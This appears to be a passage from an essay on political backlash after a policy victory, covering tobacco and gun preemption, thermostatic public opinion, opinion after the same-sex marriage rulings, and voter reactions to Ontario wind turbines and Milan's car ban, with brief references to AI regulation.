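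David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) is the standard account of how companies responded. Chief executives of large companies founded the Business Roundtable in 1972 to lobby on issues that affected them all. The number of companies with registered lobbyists in Washington rose from 175 in 1971 to nearly 2,500 in 1982. In 1978 business groups helped defeat two bills that had looked likely to pass, one to create a federal consumer protection agency and one to make it easier for unions to organize. The laws from around 1970 mostly survived, but business became much better at preventing new ones.

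The order of events fits the theory well, but there are plenty of other explanations. Inflation, a deep recession and foreign competition in the 1970s gave companies reasons to want lower costs regardless of what regulators did. Mid-decade changes to campaign finance law made it easier for companies to form political committees. Vogel himself attributed much of the rise and fall of business power to the economy, arguing that voters and politicians are more willing to impose costs on companies when they take prosperity for granted.

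A count of lobbyists also mixes two kinds of activity. Patashnik, citing Vogel, says the expansion of the federal role transformed the system of interest groups and stimulated countermobilization among conservatives and businesses. Some of the new lobbyists surely came to Washington to fight regulation, but others came because their employers now had to deal with regulators and wanted a say in the details of rules they expected to follow. This second group would have come even if no company had hoped to repeal anything.

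### Animal research

In Mississippi and Washington, the losing side organized. James Jasper and Jane Poulsen's 1993 article *Fighting Back*, on three animal rights campaigns in New York, describes institutions that organized because another institution had lost.

The first campaign, in 1976, opposed experiments on cats at the American Museum of Natural History. *The great cat mutilation* (Pettit, 2017) describes the museum as one of the animal liberation movement's earliest successful targets, although most scientists did not consider the researcher, Lester Aronson, particularly cruel. About a decade later, a group called Trans-Species Unlimited protested against drug-addiction experiments on cats at Cornell University's medical school. In response, Cornell made the pharmacologist in charge, Michiko Okamoto, return a three-year federal grant of $530,000.

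Trans-Species then targeted Ronald Wood, who studied drugs in monkeys at New York University. The director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse publicly refused to give up Wood's work, and an association of 14 New York medical schools helped defend him, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Medical Field Defends Use of Animals in Lab*. The officials said they were speaking up because Cornell had capitulated. Opponents rarely name the victory they are reacting to so plainly. Jasper and Poulsen concluded that the museum and Cornell had been vulnerable and had blundered in their responses, while the campaign at New York University failed against opponents who had expected it.

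The reaction soon spread beyond New York. At its 1989 annual meeting, the Society for Neuroscience held three sessions to recruit members for the fight against animal rights activists. The Scientist's *Neuroscience Society Fights For Animals In Research* described one of them as standing room only. *Contesting Moral Capital in Campaigns Against Animal Liberation* (1999) described a countermovement in the United States, Britain and Australia that defended farming and hunting as well as laboratories.

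Cornell's surrender was only one reason scientists organized. Activists had also harassed some researchers and occasionally used violence, and scientists would probably have organized against that even if the activists had never won a campaign. Still, the case suggests looking for countermobilization among everyone who might be targeted next, since the defeated institution may do nothing.

### Preemption as an answer to local laws

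If campaigners persuade a city council to ban smoking in restaurants, the state legislature can still overturn the ban. A company that opposes such bans could fight them in hundreds of city councils, where residents often have more influence than lobbyists, or it could persuade the legislature to pass a single law that preempts them all.

The tobacco industry took the second course. The CDC's *Preemptive State Tobacco Control Laws* (1999) dates the first preemptive state law to 1982 in New Jersey, where it covered smoking in health-care facilities and the offices of health practitioners. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) dates the industry's campaign to 1985 and describes a sharp increase in preemption laws in the 1990s. According to the review *Preemption in tobacco control*, the industry often got preemption added to bills that health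 advocates supported. The advocates then had to choose between a statewide rule with preemption and no statewide rule.

There is good evidence that these laws were a reaction to local victories. The industry's internal documents list preemption as a priority. The scope of the laws also changed with the scope of the local campaigns, as the CDC's *State Preemption of Local Tobacco Control Policies* points out. In the 1990s, when localities were restricting smoking, advertising and sales to minors, states often preempted all three. In the 2000s, when campaigners concentrated on smoking, most new preemption laws dealt only with smoking.

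Industries have since used the same method against other local laws. *Population, demographic and socioeconomic characteristics associated with state preemption laws* (Pagán, Silver and colleagues, 2025) counts the states that preempted local rules on guns, food and paid sick leave. The table combines these figures with the CDC's for tobacco.

| Local rules preempted | States at start | States at end |
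|---|---|---|
| Smoking restrictions | 18 (2000) | 12 (2010) |
| Tobacco advertising | 18 (2000) | 18 (2010) |
| Youth access to tobacco | 21 (2000) | 22 (2010) |
| Gun safety | 43 (2009) | 45 (2018) |
| Food and nutrition | 7 (2009) | 19 (2018) |
| Paid sick leave | 1 (2009) | 23 (2018) |

The number of states with tobacco preemption depends heavily on what a researcher counts. Pagán and colleagues found some kind of tobacco preemption in 38 states in 2018, while the CDC's list for 2010 had 27. Colorado, for example, is on their list but not the CDC's.

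Preemption of smoking rules has been the easiest kind to undo. Between 2000 and 2010, nine states removed it completely, through legislation, ballot measures or court rulings. Local campaigners were often ready to act once it was gone. In Illinois, Chakraborty and colleagues found that two localities passed smoke-free workplace laws while preemption was in force and 27 did so after its repeal in 2005. But of the 18 states that preempted such laws at some time between 1999 and 2021, eleven did so for the whole period. Even so, localities in five of those eleven passed workplace laws, often by covering places that the state law had missed.

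No comparable repeal happened for advertising or youth access. The CDC says local interest in those subjects had faded by the time campaigners learned that preemption could be repealed. So a preemption law may last longer than the local movement that provoked it, partly because it gives that movement less to do. Later repeals include Colorado's in 2019, after which voters approved at least nine local tobacco taxes, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Better Tobacco Control Policy Starts Locally* (2022). But *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* (Dobbs, Chadwich and colleagues, 2023) describes a recent expansion of preemption.

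Preemption delayed smoking bans, in some states by decades, but the tobacco industry still lost most of the argument about smoking indoors. During the 2000s, many states adopted comprehensive bans that cities had tried first.

Gun rights groups have held on to far more. In 1981 Morton Grove, a village near Chicago, banned handguns, and the NRA and its allies went to state legislatures to stop other places from copying it. By 2018 only New York, New Jersey, Connecticut, Massachusetts and Hawaii did not preempt local gun laws. *Missouri Citizen Perceptions*, a study of gun laws and opinion in Missouri, reports that most states that preempt local gun control have not replaced it with state gun control. It also reports that the number of states with punitive preemption, which lets a state sue local governments or officials who pass gun laws, doubled between 2009 and 2018. Repeal is rare, though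 since 2021 Colorado has let its cities pass stricter gun rules than the state's.

A city is usually in a weak position to resist its state, because the state grants its powers. American states have more protection against the federal government, which matters for the campaign to preempt state AI laws.

### When one side has steadier money

The NRA spent most of its first century teaching people to shoot. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, dates the NRA's change into a gun rights lobby to the gun control laws of the 1960s. Both sides of the modern conflict were taking shape by then, and they have fought over the same issue for decades, so researchers can study whether a fight strengthens both sides equally.

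In *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, Laschever and Meyer (2021) studied 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups from 1945 to 2015, using news reports, government records, opinion polls and data on the groups' resources. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns, but the gun rights side, which had more stable revenue, kept growing for longer and depended much less on moments of public attention. This differs from the 1996 theory of countermovements that Meyer helped to write, which, like most work on the subject, treats the two sides as roughly symmetrical.

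This result is discouraging for a movement that has just won. The fight brings both sides members and donors, but then news coverage fades. If the winners relied on coverage to raise money and the losers collect dues every year, the losers may be stronger five years after a defeat, even if the defeat didn't especially anger them. However, the study measured growth around fights and events in general, so it cannot isolate the effect of a victory. Steady revenue might also result partly from having committed members, who would have kept an organization growing anyway.

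Groups can raise more money when they face a threat, even before their opponents win anything. Roemer analyzed 225,000 donations to the NRA's political action committee and found that both the amounts and the number of donors rose substantially after school shootings, when gun owners may reasonably expect new proposals for gun control.

Financial advantages can also shrink. In the 2016 elections, the NRA and its smaller affiliates spent $54 million and gun control groups spent $3 million, according to PBS's *How Gun Control Groups Are Closing the Spending Gap with the NRA* (2020), but the gap had begun to close by 2018. The NRA has since declined, and the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *The Changing Electoral Dynamics of Guns* notes that many Democratic candidates who once feared a bad NRA rating now advertise one.

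### How often does victory provoke opposition?

All of these cases became well known, or at least were studied, because somebody fought back, so they can show how opposition develops after a victory but are a poor guide to how often it does.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that movements win 1,000 policy changes and 50 of them provoke lasting, organized opposition. Historians cover 40 of those 50, because conflict is interesting and leaves a lot of documents, but only 10 of the other 950. Someone who read all 50 histories would find opposition in 40 of them and might conclude that 80 percent of victories provoke it, when the true figure is 5 percent.

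Patashnik's 1,932 newspaper articles have the same limitation, because he chose them for mentioning backlash. The vast majority describe conservative backlashes, but the articles can't show how often policy changes provoke backlash, because he didn't also list the changes that nobody resisted. He also counted articles instead of episodes, so one long, colorful fight may contribute dozens of entries, while a trade association that quietly persuades a subcommittee to gut a rule contributes none.

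His book does include some quiet cases. As SoRelle recounts, it compares six subjects that produced backlash (health care, trade, immigration, segregated schooling, gun control and transgender rights) with the three changes, mentioned earlier, that did not. The savings and loan bailout cost taxpayers more than $100 billion, but the cost was spread across the whole country and nobody was billed separately. Welfare benefits for people with drug convictions could have caused resentment of "undeserving" recipients, yet no large countermobilization followed. Evidently, neither unpopular beneficiaries nor high costs are enough on their own to produce backlash. But Patashnik chose these three cases for contrast, so six out of nine isn't a backlash rate either.

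Choosing cases by their outcome also makes it hard to learn what causes opposition. If every case ends in a backlash, anything common to most victories, such as news coverage or a close vote, will look like a cause. Andrews's study is more convincing than most because it includes the Mississippi counties where academies never took hold. But it compares places within a single state, one notorious for resisting civil rights, and the same court order might have had less effect elsewhere.

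A better estimate would begin with a list of victories, compiled without regard to what came later, and follow each one for perhaps ten years. Even a crude version would need a rule for what counts as a victory, because legislatures pass many minor measures that no one would bother to oppose, and including them would push the rate of backlash toward zero. Campaigners need the rate among changes that seriously burden people who can organize, which is bound to be higher. In nearly every case here, the opponents were organized before the victory they fought: the Citizens' Councils, the Catholic Church, the tobacco companies, the medical schools, the NRA. These histories are therefore much better evidence about how established organizations respond to losing than about whether a victory can turn unorganized people into a countermovement.

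## Does the public move against policy once it changes?

Most people join neither a movement nor the organizations that oppose it, but both sides quote polls of them. After a movement wins, those polls often find that fewer people want further change. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argued that people want less additional change because they have already received some, just as a thermostat turns the heating off once a room warms up, even though nobody has touched the setting. Opponents can still present the drop as proof that the public has turned against the cause.

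### Relative and absolute preferences

The thermostatic model depends on a distinction that news reports about polls usually miss. An absolute preference is the level of policy that people want, whatever the present level is. A relative preference is whether they want more or less than they now have. For the public as a whole, the model relates the two as follows:

`R = P* − P`

R is the relative preference, P* is the preferred level of policy, and P is the actual level. Wlezien takes the preferred level to be that of the median person, with as many people wanting more than she does as wanting less. He assumes only that some people want more than others, and says it "would border on the absurd" to suppose that they have a specific figure in mind.

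Suppose the town with the leaf-blower dispute rates its noise rules on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a ban on every noisy machine). The residents prefer 60. The council tightens the rules twice, from 40 to 55 and then to 70. The last row of the table covers the case where the council instead stops at 55, but the residents find that they dislike the new rules.

| Situation | Preferred level (P*) | Actual policy (P) | Demand for more (R) |
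|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| After the first tightening | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| After the second tightening | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| Alternative: residents turn against the first tightening | 45 | 55 | −10 |

In the first three rows, demand for stricter rules falls from +20 to +5 to −10, although nobody has changed their mind. A newspaper that polled the town after the first tightening would find fewer people answering "too little regulation". It might report that support for noise control was collapsing, when many of those people had got what they wanted. Opinion backlash occurs only if the preferred level itself falls, as in the last row, and stays down.

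Demand is −10 both when the council overshoots and when the residents turn against the rules, so a poll question about whether there is too much or too little regulation can't distinguish the two cases. A question about repeal might. Residents who want 60 and have 70 think the council went too far, but if the only alternative were the old level of 40, they would keep the new rules because 70 is closer to what they want. Residents who now want 45 and have 55 would rather go back to 40. (This assumes that people mind rules that are too strict and rules that are too lax equally.) So most residents can think there is too much regulation and still oppose repeal.

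This comparison requires knowing people's preferred level of policy, but surveys almost never ask for it (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin 2025, *What moves (spending) mood?*). Few people could say how many billions their government should spend on health, so researchers usually have to estimate the preferred level indirectly.

### Wlezien's test on American spending

Wlezien and Soroka (2012), in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, write the test as a regression:

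`R(t) = a + b1·P(t) + b2·W(t) + e(t)`

Here t is the year, a is a constant and e is the error. Nobody has measured the preferred level, so W stands in for it, using things that ought to move it, such as the state of the economy. The important number is b1, the coefficient on policy. If it is negative, demand for more policy falls when policy rises, other things being equal, which is a thermostatic response. A coefficient of zero would suggest that the public didn't notice the change or didn't care, and a positive one that more policy increases demand for still more. Only the sign is predictable, not the exact value of −1 that the formula might suggest, because polls measure demand in percentage points and budgets measure policy in dollars.

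Wlezien chose federal spending because Congress sets it every year and pollsters had asked about it almost every year since 1973. They asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defense, big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. He calculated net support by subtracting the share answering "too much" from the share answering "too little". He then compared the yearly change in net support with the percentage change in inflation-adjusted appropriations from 1977 to 1991. He used how many more Americans disliked the Soviet Union than liked it as a proxy for the public's preferred level of defense spending.

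Each additional 1 percent of defense appropriations went with a 2.7-point fall in net support for spending more (a coefficient of −2.70). Fifteen years of data is not much, but the estimate changed only to −2.46 when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, when appropriations rose most. Stuart Soroka, who has worked with Wlezien on the model since 2001, said on the Niskanen Center podcast episode *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) that Americans wanted a lot more defense spending going into 1980, Ronald Reagan provided it, and demand for still more declined over the next several years. He also cited George W. Bush's tax cuts, after which the belief that taxes were too high declined most among the richer people who had gained most from them.

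The response to social spending was much weaker. When Wlezien tested the five social programs separately, only welfare showed a statistically significant response to its own budget. But net support for spending on each program fell by 0.18 points for each 1 percent rise in combined appropriations for all five, a fifteenth of the response for defense. People seem to have noticed whether Congress was spending more or less on social programs overall, without following each program's budget. He found no reliable response on crime, foreign aid or space exploration.

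The public's preferred level of spending also rose throughout. Wlezien estimates that real appropriations had to grow by about 4 percent a year for defense and 8 percent for social programs just to keep demand for more spending from increasing. A public that gives pollsters the same answer for twenty years may therefore want far more spending at the end than at the beginning.

Van Hauwaert and colleagues repeated the analysis for education, the environment, health and welfare with data up to 2019. The public again responded mainly to total social spending, and the level of spending it preferred rose as the economy grew. Education was the exception, with no reliable response to any kind of spending.

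### Evidence from other countries

Soroka and Wlezien (2005), in *Opinion–Policy Dynamics*, found that the British public also adjusts its preferences to changes in government spending. Their later comparison of 17 countries used surveys from four years between 1985 and 2006 that asked about cuts in government spending as a whole. In the more centralized countries, each additional percentage point of national income spent by government was associated with a fall of about 2.3 points in net support for spending, on a scale from −100 to +100. In the most federal countries, the public barely responded. Wlezien and Soroka attribute this to the difficulty of working out what any one government has done when several make policy on the same subject. The federalism result rests on only 31 observations from 13 countries, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

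*Federalism and Public Responsiveness to Policy* gives an example of that confusion. Canadians' preferences about federal welfare spending responded to provincial spending as much as to federal spending. If regulation works similarly, a movement's victories in several American states may reduce public support for a national law, even though most of the country still lacks the protection.

The response may also depend on press freedom. Hiaeshutter-Rice, Soroka and Wlezien, in *Freedom of the Press and Public Responsiveness*, matched survey data on spending preferences in 24 countries with data on government spending and press freedom. They found that in countries with few restrictions on the press, people wanted less additional welfare spending where their government already spent more. They found no such pattern in countries with many restrictions. The results for pensions were similar, though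 the evidence was weaker. For health, people responded in both groups of countries, perhaps because patients can see for themselves what the government provides.

These results are suggestive at best. The difference that press freedom made to welfare preferences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.107), and the response to welfare spending was no longer significant when the researchers left out Mexico. They describe the study as a first step. It also compares countries at roughly one time, so it can't show whether a particular public changes its answers after policy changes.

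Nearly all of this research concerns budgets, which are easy to measure. A law that makes companies test a product has no obvious size, so researchers would have to choose a number for it before including it in a regression. The evidence that people respond thermostatically to regulation is therefore thinner, and comes mostly from studies that use the party in power as a proxy for policy.

### How an inattentive public can respond

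Soroka and Wlezien (2009) argue in *Degrees of Democracy* that public opinion can respond to policy even if most people don't follow it closely. It is fair to doubt that people adjust their opinions to policy, since few could say whether Congress raised health spending last year. But the model requires only that people judge whether policy has gone too far or not far enough, and a fairly large minority can account for the whole response. Suppose that 80 people in 100 never hear about a new law and keep giving the same answers. If 10 of the other 20 switch from "too little" to "about right", net support for more falls by 10 points.

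That minority most likely learns about policy from the news. Soroka and Wlezien collected coverage since 1980 from 17 newspapers and six television stations, and used software to pick out tens of thousands of sentences reporting that spending in some area was going up or down. For defense, welfare and health, the balance of "up" and "down" sentences followed the actual budgets, and public preferences followed the coverage. This pattern didn't hold for education and the environment. Wlezien told the Niskanen Center that Fox, CNN and MSNBC gave strikingly similar signals about spending, and that Democrats and Republicans adjusted their preferences in parallel. The networks' similarity is less surprising given that they only had to agree on whether spending had gone up or down.

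Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, doubt that most people follow even this much. They assume only that voters know which party holds the White House, and that Democrats generally want government to do more and Republicans want it to do less. From that, voters can usually guess correctly which way policy is moving. The Affordable Care Act is their example. Its requirement that people buy insurance came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the plan resembled one that Mitt Romney, a Republican, had put forward in Massachusetts. The public still saw it as decidedly liberal, because a Democratic president championed it and Democrats supplied almost all the votes.

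*Beyond the Thermostat*, a working paper by the same researchers, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, shows how this could make opinion swing back and forth. Their example uses a scale from 0 on the left to 100 on the right, with Democratic governments making policy at 30 and Republican ones at 70. A third of voters are to the left of both parties, a third are between them, and a third are to the right of both. Under a Democratic government, only the left-hand third wants government to do more. When a Republican government takes over, the middle third joins them, and the share wanting more government jumps from 33 to 67 percent even though no voter has changed position.

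Van Hauwaert and colleagues tested whether Americans respond to spending itself or only to the president's party, and found that they respond to both. Net support for social spending was about three points lower under Democratic presidents, after allowing for actual government spending, and accounting for the president's party hardly changed the estimated response to spending. Wlezien had found no separate party effect in 1995, so people may have become more likely to infer policy from the president's party as the parties grew apart.

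Public demand for a movement's policies could therefore fall as soon as its allies take office, before any of those policies pass. A drop in the polls that is blamed on a particular law may have begun with the election.

### Three types of issue

If people infer policy from which party is in power, the thermostatic response, in which opinion moves against policy, should appear only on issues where the parties regularly disagree. Coggins and colleagues assembled 66 series of American opinion data, each covering a different policy area, and tested 34 of them. For each issue, they calculated whether opinion moved away from the president's party in an average year. They divided the issues into three types.

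**Partisan issues** include taxes, health, abortion, gun control and the regulation of business. On 20 of the 21 partisan issues, opinion moved away from the president's party on average. The movement was statistically significant for about half of them, using a lenient one-tailed test. Opinion on regulating business moved by about 0.4 points a year, or a little over three points in an eight-year presidency. A swing of that size would explain only about a fifth of a fifteen-point fall in support for a regulation.

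**Nonpartisan issues** include Social Security, crime, education, public lands and the space program. The parties have sometimes fought over some of these, but not consistently enough for voters to infer much from a change of president. Opinion moved away from the president's party on only four of the ten issues, and never significantly. This conflicts with Soroka and Wlezien's expectation that the public would respond on any issue important enough to attract attention. Voters plainly care about Social Security and crime, yet opinion on them did not follow party control.

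**Cultural-shift issues** are racial equality, women's equality and gay rights. Support for equality rose by roughly four to seven points per decade, whichever party was in office. Some of the rise came from younger generations replacing older ones, and some from people changing their minds. The share choosing the most egalitarian answer on the role of women was 21 percent in the oldest generation and 70 percent in the youngest, but it also rose by more than 22 points within generations between 1972 and 2008. Government policy also moved toward equality over these decades, and the public did not respond by asking for less, which in the model's terms means that its preferred level kept rising.

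Climate change makes a useful contrast. *Beyond Thermostatic Response*, a commentary from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, reports that the share of Democrats who worried a great deal about global warming fell from 58 percent in 2007 to 36 percent in 2011, while the share of Republicans fell from 24 to 13 percent. It attributes the decline to a thermostatic response because it came around the election of Barack Obama and affected both parties. This is plausible, but the main climate bill of those years never became law, so any such response would have been to the president or the debate about the bill. A deep recession was also under way. The share of Americans who believed that the effects of warming had already begun also fell, from 61 percent in 2008 to 50 percent in 2010. That question doesn't mention policy, so this decline counts as thermostatic only if people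 answer factual questions as a way of telling politicians to slow down.

The three types are easier to apply to the past than to the present. Coggins and colleagues admit that their classification is partly subjective, and they made it using decades of data. Issues can also change type. Republicans opposed Social Security until it became too popular to attack. Even within a type, the size of the swings varies. Opinion on abortion moves against the president's party, as it does on other partisan issues, but has stayed between about 60 and 70 percent liberal for decades.

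### What each type predicts for a movement that wins

On a partisan issue, a winning movement should expect demand for further change to fall. Demand may drop below zero, because a governing party tends to pass what its own supporters want, and their views usually differ from the median voter's. Opponents can then truthfully say that most people think the policy has gone too far. But the public also becomes more sympathetic to the movement when policy moves against it, which gives the movement some protection. If a new council in the noisy town cut its rules from 70 to 45, demand for stricter ones would rise from −10 to +15 without any campaigning.

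On a nonpartisan issue, a victory may leave public opinion almost unchanged, and a change of president shouldn't matter much either. This helps a movement that wants its law left alone, but it helps a quiet repeal just as much, because people who never noticed the law are unlikely to notice its removal. The victory can also make the issue partisan. If one party supplies nearly all the votes for a law and the other campaigns against it, voters gain a party signal they previously lacked.

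On a cultural-shift issue, support should keep rising after the victory, and opponents should find fewer potential recruits in each generation. Only three of the 34 issues that Coggins and colleagues tested fit this pattern, though many campaigners would like to believe that their own cause does. A few years of rising support can't show that an issue fits, because the upward half of a thermostatic cycle looks the same as the start of a long trend. Polling on AI regulation has this problem too, because its history is short. Better evidence would be support that keeps growing after policy has moved in the movement's direction and its allies have taken office.

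## Do voters turn against a cause or its sponsors after it wins?

Pollsters usually ask whether same-sex marriage should be legal. This measures an absolute preference, so if fewer people say yes after a court legalizes it, some have turned against it. Same-sex marriage is therefore a good test of whether victories cause opinion backlash, and researchers have studied it more closely than any other case.

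Losing votes is a separate risk, because people can agree with a policy's aim and still vote against the politicians who burdened them with it. The best studies of this risk are about wind turbines and polluting cars.

### Opinion after the marriage rulings

Before the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), commentators on the left and the right warned that a broad ruling might enrage the public. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal, had voiced the same worry. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) tested it in an experiment with 2,402 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person read one of four randomly assigned news stories. In two invented stories, Oregon legalized same-sex marriage, once through a court and once through the legislature. The third story described a gay pride parade,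 and the fourth, about gun control, served as the comparison.

Reading about legalization did not make people colder toward gay men and lesbians or less likely to support same-sex marriage. This was also true of evangelical Christians and people who strongly believe in social hierarchy, two groups that earlier research had suggested were especially likely to react negatively.

An invented story may be too weak to anger anyone, but a real victory came in June 2013, when the Court cleared the way for same-sex marriage in California and struck down most of the Defense of Marriage Act on the same day. Within days, Bishin and colleagues gave the gun control story to a new sample and found only tiny differences from the earlier answers.

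These experiments were better at detecting a sudden, large reaction than anything else. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 600 people, too few to reliably detect a difference of three or four percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Mechanical Turk workers aren't a cross-section of Americans, though the researchers also found no backlash in larger surveys. Answers collected within days of a ruling also can't show whether a reaction lasts, which is part of the researchers' own definition of backlash.

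In *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, Flores and Barclay used repeated surveys of the same people to compare residents of different states around the same 2013 rulings. Antigay attitudes fell most in states that had just gained same-sex marriage. The best explanations seemed to be that the new law made same-sex marriage look legitimate or that it reflected a consensus that was already forming. Flores and Barclay found little sign of backlash, or of supporters and opponents moving further apart.

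States did not gain same-sex marriage at random, so attitudes may have been improving faster anyway in the states that gained it. European evidence helps a little. *Same-Sex Marriage and Attitudes Toward Sexual Minorities* found that acceptance of gay people rose by 3.6 points after countries legally recognized same-sex couples, and that the rise began only then. If changing opinion had simply produced the laws, the rise should have started earlier.

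*Obergefell* seems to have changed Americans' perceptions of public support for same-sex marriage more than their own opinions of it. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) reports an experiment with more than 1,600 people before the ruling. Some read a fake expert opinion that the Court would probably rule for same-sex marriage, and others read that it probably wouldn't. Those told to expect a favorable ruling believed that same-sex marriage had more public support, and they also became more favorable toward it themselves.

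Tankard and Paluck surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March 2015 and late July, four weeks after the real ruling. Respondents' estimates of public support for gay marriage rose, but their own opinions did not reliably change. Tankard said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* that personal opinions are tied to other views, such as religious ones, that keep them stable. Four weeks may have been too short for opinions to change. The survey also had no comparison group, since the ruling applied to the whole country at once.

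### The fifteen states that waited for the federal ruling

The main evidence of backlash comes from a study by the psychologist Eugene Ofosu and colleagues, which McGill University (2019) announced. They analyzed about a million responses, collected over twelve years, for both explicit bias, which people report when asked, and implicit bias, which researchers infer from how quickly people sort words and pictures. Both kinds of antigay bias were already falling before any change in the law.

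After a state legalized same-sex marriage, antigay bias there fell about twice as fast as before, Courthouse News reported. But in the fifteen states that had not legalized it by the time of *Obergefell*, bias rose immediately after the ruling.

A national average can hide a split like this. If support rises by 3 points in states with three-quarters of the population and falls by 6 points in the rest, national support rises by less than 1 point, and a pollster would report no change. Bishin and colleagues looked for reactions among evangelicals and other groups likely to object, but a person's state may matter too, so a movement that wins nationally could lose support in the states where it was weakest.

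Ofosu's colleague Eric Hehman suggested that support in the fifteen states had not yet reached a tipping point at which the majority would accept the ruling. He told Inverse that the data could not explain the rise and that he suspected the rise had later evened out. If it did, it would not count as opinion backlash in the strict sense.

Only about a dozen states legalized same-sex marriage by a vote of the legislature or the public before *Obergefell*, so most of the 35 states that had it by then must have legalized it because a court ordered it, in many cases a federal court. The finding therefore does not contrast states that chose same-sex marriage with states that had it forced on them. The other fifteen differed mainly in being last, and they were probably more conservative to begin with. The data also came from volunteers who visited a research website, and a controversial ruling may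 change who volunteers.

An American ruling may have affected opinion abroad. Turnbull-Dugarte (2020) used Israeli interviews from the European Social Survey, treating exposure to the news of *Obergefell* as if it were random. He found that the news increased hostility toward homosexuality, especially among women, and called this an anticipatory backlash. The finding comes from one country in one survey round, so it justifies looking for similar cases more than expecting them.

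### Wind turbines in Ontario

In 2009, Ontario's Liberal government passed the Green Energy Act, which offered wind developers long contracts at a guaranteed price and took away towns' power to refuse turbines. In a 2010 poll, 90 percent of Ontarians supported wind power in their own region. Yet more than 50 local groups organized against the turbines. The Liberals lost their majority by one seat at the 2011 election, and journalists blamed rural anger.

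That explanation is hard to test because turbines might go to places that were already turning against the government. Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, argued that Ontario's policy largely removed this problem because developers earned most where the wind was strongest, wind strength is unrelated to party loyalty, and communities could not make developers build elsewhere. Stokes compared 6,186 precincts, averaging 350 voters each, in the 2003, 2007 and 2011 elections. By 2011, 184 of them had a turbine proposal and 52 had an operating turbine.

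The Liberals' share of the vote fell by 4 to 5 percentage points more in precincts with a proposed turbine than in similar precincts without one, and by 8 to 10 points more where a turbine was running. The loss was detectable up to three kilometers away. As a check, Stokes used wind strength to predict where developers would propose turbines, then compared the change in the Liberal vote in 354 pairs of otherwise similar precincts. The estimated loss was about 8 points within three kilometers of a proposed turbine.

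Voters mostly blamed the politicians responsible for the policy. The federal Liberal Party, which had no say over it, lost only about a quarter as much in the same places. Turnout rose by about 2 points in precincts with a proposal, but most of the lost votes seem to have come from existing voters switching parties.

Altogether, the party lost about 6,050 votes this way, and Stokes acknowledges that turbines may not have changed the result in any district. The government still halted new wind projects after the election. Stokes could not measure how many votes the Liberals gained elsewhere from people who liked the policy, because the study left out districts where nobody had proposed a turbine, including the big cities. The study therefore shows how many votes the party lost near turbines, but not whether the policy reduced its vote overall.

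### Milan's ban on polluting cars

In Milan, researchers could study individuals who lost money from a policy instead of comparing precincts. In July 2018 the city's center-left mayor announced Area B, a weekday ban on the most polluting vehicles across most of the city. Owners of the affected cars reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17 percent of a typical resident's annual income. Lega, a right-wing populist party, led the opposition and tried to collect enough signatures to abolish the ban.

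Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, used a survey of 1,073 car owners to compare people whose cars fell on either side of the rules. Europe sorts cars into emissions categories by when manufacturers built them. The ban covered diesel cars in the Euro 4 category but not Euro 4 petrol cars, and it covered neither fuel in the newer Euro 5 category. Diesel owners may differ politically from petrol owners, and people with older cars from people with newer ones, so the researchers compared the two gaps. Some invented figures for the share voting for Lega show the method:

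| Car | Diesel | Petrol | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 5 (neither banned) | 24% | 22% | 2 points |
| Euro 4 (only diesel banned) | 36% | 22% | 14 points |

The 2-point gap is the ordinary difference between diesel and petrol owners. The ban would account for the other 12.

The estimate was 13.5 points, in a sample where about 24 percent voted for Lega. It is for the European Parliament election of May 2019, before the ban on Euro 4 diesels took effect, so these owners were reacting to a cost that was mostly still to come. The researchers found no effect when they applied the same method to newer cars that the ban did not cover, or to changes in voting before the mayor announced the ban.

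Owners of banned cars did not turn against environmentalism. They were as likely as other owners to support climate neutrality by 2050 and to take short showers, and they were more interested in paying a company to plant a tree. They were also 36 points more likely to say that governments and big firms, more than citizens, were responsible for protecting the environment. Lega had criticized the ban as a burden on poorer residents, and the owners' answers suggest that they accepted that part of its message.

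The mayor's Democratic Party lost no detectable support among them. About half of the people who switched to Lega had previously voted for small parties, and only 3 percent came from the Democratic Party. A survey that measured only whether voters punished the incumbent would have missed this reaction.

Compensation may have prevented this backlash. The city offered affected residents money toward a replacement vehicle or public transport, at first only to people on low incomes. Owners who received help were no more likely to switch to Lega than owners whose cars were never banned. But residents had to apply, and those who did may have been better informed or friendlier to the city government. Colantone and colleagues also don't know who had received the money by election day, so some of the effect may come from people who only expected it. The voting data are also imperfect because they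 come from a January 2021 survey that asked people to recall their votes in elections going back to 2016.

### Why votes can change when attitudes don't

The two sets of studies conflict less than they seem to. The marriage studies mostly measured attitudes in the general public, and *Obergefell* did not cost anyone money. Stokes and Colantone measured votes among people who lived near wind turbines or could no longer drive their car to work. In Milan, the same people supported climate policy and voted for its loudest critics.

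The size of the affected group also matters. If a policy lowers a party's support by 10 points among 3 percent of voters, the party's total support falls by 0.3 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Politicians may still notice, because the losses are concentrated in a few districts and the voters they lost hold protests. Ontario's government gave in to a minority although most of the public was still on its side.

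Rules on frontier models would put few voters in the position of a Milan diesel owner, unless the rules affected them visibly, such as by raising prices or making a product unavailable.

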